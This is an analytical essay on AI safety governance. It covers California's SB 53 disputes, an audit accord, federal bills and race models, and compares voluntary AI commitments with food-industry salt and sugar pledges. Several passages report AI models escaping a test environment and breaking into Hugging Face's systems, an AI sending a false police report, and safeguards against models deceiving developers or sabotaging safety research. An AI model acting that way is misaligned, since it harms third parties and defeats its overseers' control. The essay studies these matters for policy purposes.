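The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model's safety report, says this was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model was that capable.

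The Midas Project, the watchdog that had earlier criticised xAI's late framework, said this rating triggered another requirement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The watchdog said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

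OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safety report had clarified it. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

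OpenAI was therefore cautious about the model's hacking ability but not about its autonomy. It assumed that the model was highly capable at hacking, though this was unproven, and that it fell short on autonomy, though the company had no reliable test for this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI could have clarified it before it had a model to release. A company that interprets its own rule on release day has a reason to prefer the less demanding reading, though OpenAI may have meant the rule that way from the start.

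Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In September the Midas Project made a second accusation. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments with its Astra models, including one on losing control of a model, but had not done so, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This accusation should be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published. Neither accusation is known to have led to a fine.

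### Why the hacking incident wasn't covered

The law also did not cover the most serious AI incident of the year, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The incident did not trigger California's reporting rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

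Under California's first AI safety law, a model can break into another company's servers without its developer having to report it, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, has called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

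Officials and campaigners have turned to other laws and to public pressure. In August several state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), complaining that the company had not confirmed that its test environment was isolated. In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents too, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. If the court accepts the case, private groups will have a way to challenge AI developers that SB 53 did not give them.

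In August, OpenAI asked California for a tougher law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors. Both motives are plausible and resemble those of food companies that ask for a mandate after changing their own recipes.

California relies mostly on companies to report themselves, even for the incidents its law covers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists and whistleblowers. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed who counts as a whistleblower. The new protections apply only to staff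 whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a manager overrule the safety staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Assure Act, a California bill proposed in December, would put outside safety auditors in the major AI companies and regulate more developers (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The White House accord, made only two months earlier, included a promise of outside audits.

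### Whether the laws encourage vaguer promises

Suppose one developer's framework promises 30 days of outside testing before each release, and another's promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both stop testing after 20 days, the first has broken the law and the second can argue that it hasn't. California's law gives the first developer no credit for promising more. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

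Some later company actions fit this incentive. OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on unclear wording. Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. In May OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, which could let it leave more ambitious promises in a framework that the state might not enforce.

But the laws can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to loosen their frameworks in spring 2025, before California passed its law. Anthropic mainly blamed competition for its 2026 change. The fines are also too small to be a strong reason to rewrite a framework, although a company might worry more about how a broken promise would look in a lawsuit.

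A researcher could test the idea by counting the deadlines, numerical thresholds and words such as "appropriate" in versions of each framework from before and after January 2026. The result would be hard to interpret, since companies have other reasons to revise their frameworks.

Lawmakers can reduce the incentive without writing every safety rule themselves. New York's requirement for detail is one way to do this, if its new office enforces it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats the amount of detail in a framework as one of the main choices California still has to make. It defends the law's basic approach of letting companies design their own safety practices and having government check them, because AI changes too fast for fixed rules. But it says the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it learns of serious incidents.

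The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. It reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and points to signs of a consensus that developers should have to publish and implement safety frameworks.

### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

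President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

Senators tried several times in September 2026 to pass AI legislation of their own. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

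These talks had stalled by 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked Democrat Mark Warner's bill on AI safety reviews, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

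Two weeks earlier, the Senate had also blocked the AI Emergency Button Act. John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried to advance it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That procedure avoids a long debate, but a single senator can stop it, so we can't infer much from the failure about how many senators supported the bill.

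In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That could be very hard to prove about a model that nobody has used yet.

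Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The scope of the provision matters a great deal because a federal law could replace the duties in California and New York with weaker ones. A single national rule would also spare developers from following several different state laws, so they have reason to want one whether or not it is strict.

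### The UK's choice to wait

The UK has no law that makes AI safety disclosures compulsory. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come first.

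There is a reasonable case for this order, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese and would find rules shared by many countries harder to avoid than British ones. But a compact without penalties would be another voluntary agreement, this time between governments, and the G20 includes China and the United States, whose president opposes federal AI legislation. The UK could also act without waiting for the other members, by requiring disclosure from any company that offers a frontier model to British users, much as New York will for models operating in the state.

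## What the food record predicts for AI commitments, and where the comparison fails

Food companies have been making voluntary agreements with governments for more than twenty years, and AI developers for a little over three. Using the food record to forecast how AI commitments will turn out is inference by analogy, and nobody appears to have tested the comparison systematically. A study of bread reformulation can suggest what to look for in AI, but it can't show that AI companies will behave as bread manufacturers did.

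The food cases suggest that AI companies will mostly keep promises that are cheap or that match existing plans. They also suggest that the companies' own reports will show what they did but not whether it worked, and that their efforts will weaken when the threat of a law fades or rivals don't follow. The AI record so far mostly fits these predictions, with some important exceptions. Most differences between the industries make voluntary agreements seem less suitable for AI than for food, although having few frontier developers is an advantage.

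### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Who set the target | A number? | Who measured | Credible threat? | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK salt, 2003–2010 | Government agency, after consulting industry | Yes | The agency | Yes | 85 types of food | Intake fell but missed the goal |
| UK salt, 2011–2017 | Government, with more industry influence | Yes | Companies, then officials | Faded | 76 types of food, but some big companies stayed out | Companies met 52% of average targets |
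| English calorie pledge, 2012 | Government and industry | Not for each company | Companies | Vague | 29 companies with plans by 2013 | Unknown |
| UK sugar, 2015–2020 | Government agency | Yes | Officials, with purchased data | Vague | Ten types of food | 3.5% fall against a 20% target |
| UK milk drinks, 2018–2020 | Government agency | Yes | Officials, with purchased data | Yes, a tax | Bottled milk drinks | 29.7% fall against a 20% target |
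| US calories, 2010–2012 | The companies | Yes | Outside researchers | Nothing specific | A quarter of Americans' calories | Beat the target but not the earlier trend |
| US food dyes, 2025–2026 | Each company | Mostly dates | The FDA, and anyone who reads labels | Yes, from some states | Companies that chose to pledge | 12 of 32 pledges complete |
| White House AI promises, 2023 | Government and companies | No | Outside researchers, from companies' documents | Weak | 16 companies | Evidence for about half |
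| Seoul AI promises, 2024 | Governments and companies | No, but a deadline | Outsiders, from published frameworks | Unclear | 20 companies | 12 published frameworks |
| White House AI accord, 2026 | Government and companies | No, but dates | Auditors the companies hire | Weak | Six companies | Too early to tell |

Among the UK cases, milk drinks beat their target by the widest margin. They had a numerical target, outside data and a specific tax that ministers might impose, but sugar is also easier to remove from a milkshake than from a biscuit. The American calorie pledge also had a numerical target and outside measurement, but it seems to have added little because it required less than the companies were already doing.

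None of the AI agreements sets a numerical target for safety itself. The nearest equivalents are deadlines, so these agreements look most like the dye pledges. But the dye pledges are easier to verify, because anyone can read a cereal label, while hardly anyone can check how a developer protects its model weights.

Ten cases that differ in so many ways can't show which feature matters most. *Using regulation as a last resort?*, a 2015 report by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, covers a larger sample of 161 voluntary schemes, many of them environmental. It gives schemes separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how ambitious their targets were, whether companies met them, and how many companies took part.

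One of the charity's overall measures multiplies these scores. Suppose a scheme has ambitious targets (1) and its members meet them (1), but hardly any companies join (0). The average score is 0.67, but the product is 0, which is closer to the scheme's real effect.

Of the 161 schemes, 82% scored low on at least one of the three. Among schemes that ran alongside other policies, such as taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored medium or high on everything the charity could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. Environmental schemes did better than others, though most still scored low on at least one.

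These figures support the idea that a threat helps, but they are rough. The RSPB had data on all three scores for fewer than a fifth of the schemes, and the 8% group includes schemes for which it had no information about a threat. For most schemes, it couldn't tell whether the scheme had caused any change. The RSPB also campaigns for environmental regulation.

### Compliance: companies keep cheap promises

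In England's Responsibility Deal, many companies pledged what they were already doing. Australia's current voluntary sugar targets have a similar problem. The government had meant to set them so that about a third of products would already comply, but *Estimating the potential impact of the Australian government's reformulation targets*, a study of household purchases, found that more than half did before the programme began. With targets this easy, a government can report high compliance on the first day. The study estimated that the targets would remove only 0.9 grams of sugar per person per day, compared with 4.2 grams if Australia adopted the UK's targets.

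The AI record at first looks similar to the food record. All 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments reported what their models could do, which costs little. Protecting model weights is expensive, and the companies averaged only 17% on it (counting Palantir as zero), though secrecy may partly explain the low score.

The Seoul commitments are a better test because the same companies made both an easy promise and a hard one. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, and ten of the original sixteen signatories did it. Holding back a model that can't be made safe could make a company lose its place in the market. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before ever having to keep it, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival was careless.

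To test whether companies mainly keep cheap promises, we have to guess the costs in advance, because afterwards we could call any kept promise cheap. We can do this for the accord. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is cheap for companies this large, but delaying a product because the auditor found a problem is expensive. We should therefore expect most or all of the six companies to hire auditors, and few to delay a model because of what the auditors find.

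Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with the view that companies only do what requires little sacrifice. Anthropic hadn't promised the delay, so it doesn't contradict a prediction about promises. But a company willing to make that sacrifice without having promised to might also make a similar one to keep a commitment.

The prediction would look wrong if two or more of the accord's signatories held back a flagship model for at least a month in 2027 because of an auditor's findings, without being legally required to. It would also look wrong, for the opposite reason, if several of the six still had no auditor by the end of January.

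### Verification: reports of activity, not effect

A company usually knows how many recipes it has changed or tests it has run, but it is harder to find out whether these made anyone healthier or safer, and the results may be less flattering.

*Assessment of the Commitments and Performance of the European Food Industry* examined 17 large makers of packaged food and drink, 14 of which had promised to limit advertising to children under 12. Companies with stronger marketing promises did not sell healthier products than companies with weaker ones. The promises may still have had an effect, because makers of sweets and fizzy drinks may have promised more in response to greater criticism.

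The other study, *Assessing the healthiness of UK food companies' product portfolios*, covers the ten largest food and drink companies in the UK. Healthy products rose from 44% of their sales in 2015 to 51% in 2018, but without soft drinks, the share fell from 7% to 6%. The improvement came mostly from drinks, probably because of the sugar levy. A company reporting only its overall figure could have credited the improvement to its own voluntary efforts.

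AI companies' reports also describe activity. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, which doesn't show whether its products became harder to misuse. The best evidence that self-reports can mislead is METR's finding that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. That is one report from one company, and few other AI companies have let an outsider check a report this way.

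Developers do sometimes report failures, however. In the best counterexample, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, although California's law didn't require it to. OpenAI described what the models had done, not how many precautions it had taken. But a break-in at another company would have been hard to keep quiet. Anthropic has also published its shortfalls, but these mostly concerned its procedures.

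The accord's auditors could provide a much better test of self-reporting in 2027. Suppose auditors at four of the six companies get access to internal data, measure how often the safety controls fail, and publish the results. If those failure rates roughly match the ones the companies had already reported, we should trust self-reporting a good deal more than the food record suggests.

### Backsliding: effort weakens without a threat or company

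Campbell's put salt back into its soups when sales were weak, and the UK let its 2017 salt targets expire without replacing them. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that their promises depend partly on what their rivals do.

Other developers have loosened their promises with less explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked updates that xAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks during the study. Some weakened promises without a clear justification. For instance, a promise of outside red-teaming of safeguards disappeared between versions, and firm wording became discretionary. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

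Economic theory gives a reason to expect this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical developers that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A faster developer is more likely to win the market but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each developer counts only a third of the risk it adds and gets the full benefit of its head start.

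A developer will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated hazard (roughly, the risk of catastrophe) by enough. In a race between *N* developers, the minimum reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

In this formula, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan uses three developers, with *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5. The minimum reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25%. If a common rule slowed all three together, none would fall behind a rival, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

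| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One nearly stops | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The developer that nearly stops achieves just over a quarter of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat, which is more than Anthropic seemed to expect when it dropped its promise to pause. But a voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

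The numbers are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race comes from a worked example by Lifland's forecasting group. Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes developers race at an assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real developers race that fast. If the full-speed chance is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes developers race at the assumed speed.

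*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence about how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 people competing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback at the end.

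Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The researchers had not planned to test this, and neither of their planned hypotheses was supported, so the finding needs to be confirmed in another experiment. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind made players less careful is even weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

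Two cases fit the prediction badly. In September 2026, although the threat of a federal AI law was weak, six companies promised outside audits, which the Biden administration had not obtained in 2023. In the UK, official urine surveys suggest that salt intake stopped falling while ministers were still making threats. Companies can apparently increase their efforts without a threat, for example after an embarrassing incident, and progress can stall even when there is one.

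OpenAI's clause about careless rivals offers a clear test of the prediction, though we would learn little from a year in which no rival is careless. Suppose that in 2027 another company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and Congress still hasn't passed a law. If OpenAI publicly declined to use the clause, and Anthropic and Google also kept their safeguards, that would count against the prediction.

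### Measurement, speed and irreversible harm

Voluntary agreements are harder to use for AI than for food because AI risk has no agreed unit. Two laboratories that test the same loaf will find about the same amount of salt, but if a developer promised a 20% cut in the risk of its model helping a terrorist, nobody would know how to check. A company therefore can't easily promise a result, and outsiders can't easily show that it fell short. Laws have the same problem, which is partly why California's law requires companies to follow a procedure.

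People can measure parts of the problem, such as how many days outsiders spent testing a model or how often its safeguards stopped a standard set of attacks. Like recipe data, these measures are useful, but they can improve without AI becoming safer. In the food case, the average sugar content of products fell while the total amount of sugar people bought rose.

Something similar happens in Gan's model when every developer raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The developers feel safer going faster, so they also raise the share used for capabilities from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only from 75% to 54%.

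Governments also have time to correct a failed food agreement. Salt harms people over years, so a missed target does limited damage before officials can set another. The UK has missed its salt goal for years, which has probably cost lives, but new targets could still help. An AI catastrophe might happen all at once, before a government could try again.

Partial compliance is worth less in AI for the same reason. If ten bakers each sell a tenth of a country's bread and nine of them cut salt by 20%, salt from bread falls by 18%, nearly as much as if all ten had complied. If nine of ten AI developers stop their models from helping to make a biological weapon, a terrorist can still use the tenth developer's model. The RSPB advises against voluntary schemes where a risk is serious and irreversible or poorly understood, or where nearly everyone has to comply, and frontier AI arguably meets all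 of these conditions.

AI models also change faster than food products. Food companies had four years to meet the 2006 salt targets, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. An audit of one model may be little evidence about the next, and a commitment reviewed only every four years would be useless. This is mostly an argument against AI agreements, but it is a stronger argument against slow legislation. Developers can agree on a new test in weeks, while the UK government has spent sixteen months on food reporting without publishing a consultation.

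### Nuclear power and aviation

A frightening accident can make an industry take its own promises seriously. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation.

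Other factors reinforced peer pressure. The institute's inspections now influence the premiums that plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer, so poor safety costs a plant money. Federal regulators also oversee plant safety. And most American power companies at the time were local monopolies, so they could help another company run its reactors safely without losing many customers.

One bad nuclear accident could turn the public against every operator. AI developers are in much the same position, and the hacking incidents of 2026 may have helped bring about the accord for this reason. But the accord copies the nuclear industry's inspections without most of what made them work. No insurer charges signatories more after a bad audit, no regulator with comparable powers backs the accord, and the signatories compete fiercely for the same customers.

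In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar groups could draw on AI companies' expertise. But airlines also answer to regulators that can ground their aircraft. These cases are therefore good evidence that voluntary groups can add to regulation, but much weaker evidence that they can replace it.

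Researchers who compare AI with such industries tend to be doubtful about self-regulation. RAND examined seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It questions whether self-regulation is adequate given the competitive pressure on AI companies, but also warns that overly strict security rules could keep out small firms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI developers' voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six criteria, including accountability. It gives no failing marks to a model based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These ratings are the paper's own judgements and do not measure safety.

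### Few companies, and leaders who say they are afraid

Six company heads signed the accord, while the Responsibility Deal had 776 partners, most of which never joined the salt pledge. With so few frontier developers, a government can bring most of them into an agreement and quickly notice who is missing. Poor performers are also easier to spot. In the UK sugar programme, category averages concealed the gap between the best and worst companies in each food category, which averaged 18 percentage points according to *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies*.

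This difference favours AI agreements. In Gan's model, developers also race less hard when there are fewer of them. Two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capabilities and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four devote 95% and face an 81% chance. But each developer that stays out of an agreement matters more. A biscuit maker that stays out of a sugar agreement leaves one brand unchanged, whereas a leading AI developer that stays out can give all the others a reason to hurry. The accord includes no Chinese developers.

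Some AI leaders also say they fear what they are building, which food company leaders would probably not say about their products. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A company whose leaders believe this has a reason to be careful even if no customer or regulator is watching. Anthropic's training delay suggests that the belief sometimes affects what companies do.

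Fear can also make a company go faster. If its leaders think a careless rival would otherwise build dangerous AI first, they may decide it is safest to win the race. More danger doesn't necessarily make people more careful, either. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, raising a player's maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development. A game is a poor guide to how executives behave, and its players risked only their own winnings. Still, leaders' fears probably give AI agreements a modest advantage without removing the need to check what companies do.

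### The slowdown lawsuit

A salt target leaves bakers free to compete on price and to sell as much bread as they like. An agreement to slow down AI would restrict the very thing developers compete on, which could make it illegal.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. They claim to represent subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

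Agreeing with an essay may not amount to agreeing to slow down, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies did more than share an opinion. No court appears to have ruled on this yet. The subscribers don't object to companies asking for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety, so the lawsuit is partly an argument for public rules.

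Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in the essay, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. "Moat-digging" here means trying to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

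Many specialists also dislike the idea of an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of competition-law experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help, such as a Justice Department letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Another warned that a Supreme Court decision may stop courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The Chamber published only a selection of anonymous answers and didn't say how many experts replied, so the report is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

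Others see more room under existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more safety work together than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal competition law. Schnabel and Crane (2026) discuss a proposed federal bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

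Competition law is therefore an obstacle to voluntary agreements on speed, but much less of one to most other safety promises. A company can hire an auditor, publish a framework or delay its own training without an agreement with a rival. In Gan's model, however, slowing down together would reduce the risk most. A law that set the same pace for every developer would avoid the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

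### The case for voluntary action as preparation for law

Voluntary promises can give legislators something to copy. AI companies were publishing safety frameworks before California and New York required them by law, and companies that had already published one could hardly say it was impossible. This is the best argument so far for the voluntary AI agreements, even though many of the frameworks are weak.

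Food companies are doing something similar by publishing healthy sales figures before the UK requires it. The RSPB has doubts about voluntary schemes but thinks they can be useful in the interim for testing new approaches and improving the design of later policy. Magnusson and Reeve's regulatory scaffolding depends on the same idea.

A voluntary commitment can also carry a penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a prize. Working unsafely is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to working safely. If both agree, either can be punished for breaking the commitment, but a developer that refuses to commit faces no punishment.

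The model identifies when such commitments are needed. If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, private and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between

1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the middle range runs from 33% to 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Below 33%, the group does better by taking the risk, so a penalty on all unsafe work would do harm. Han and colleagues find that commitments with punishment improve safety in the middle range more than punishment alone, while leaving developers free to take the smaller risks.

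The model's reassuring result about smaller risks assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also killed other people, a 30% chance of one would be far too high. This problem doesn't undermine the case for penalising broken promises, and California's law already applies a version of that idea by fining companies that don't follow their own frameworks. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that such penalties work only if a promise is specific enough to tell whether the company broke it.

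Voluntary action can also delay the law it is supposed to lead to. Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter rules. If legislators copy a weak promise, they may make its gaps permanent. Gan points out that turning the accord into law would still leave each company free to go as fast as it liked.

The first audits under the accord could show legislators how much access an auditor needs, how long the work takes and which questions companies resist answering. But the accord requires auditors to report only to a committee of the company's own board, so legislators will learn little unless the companies publish the results or at least give them to the government.
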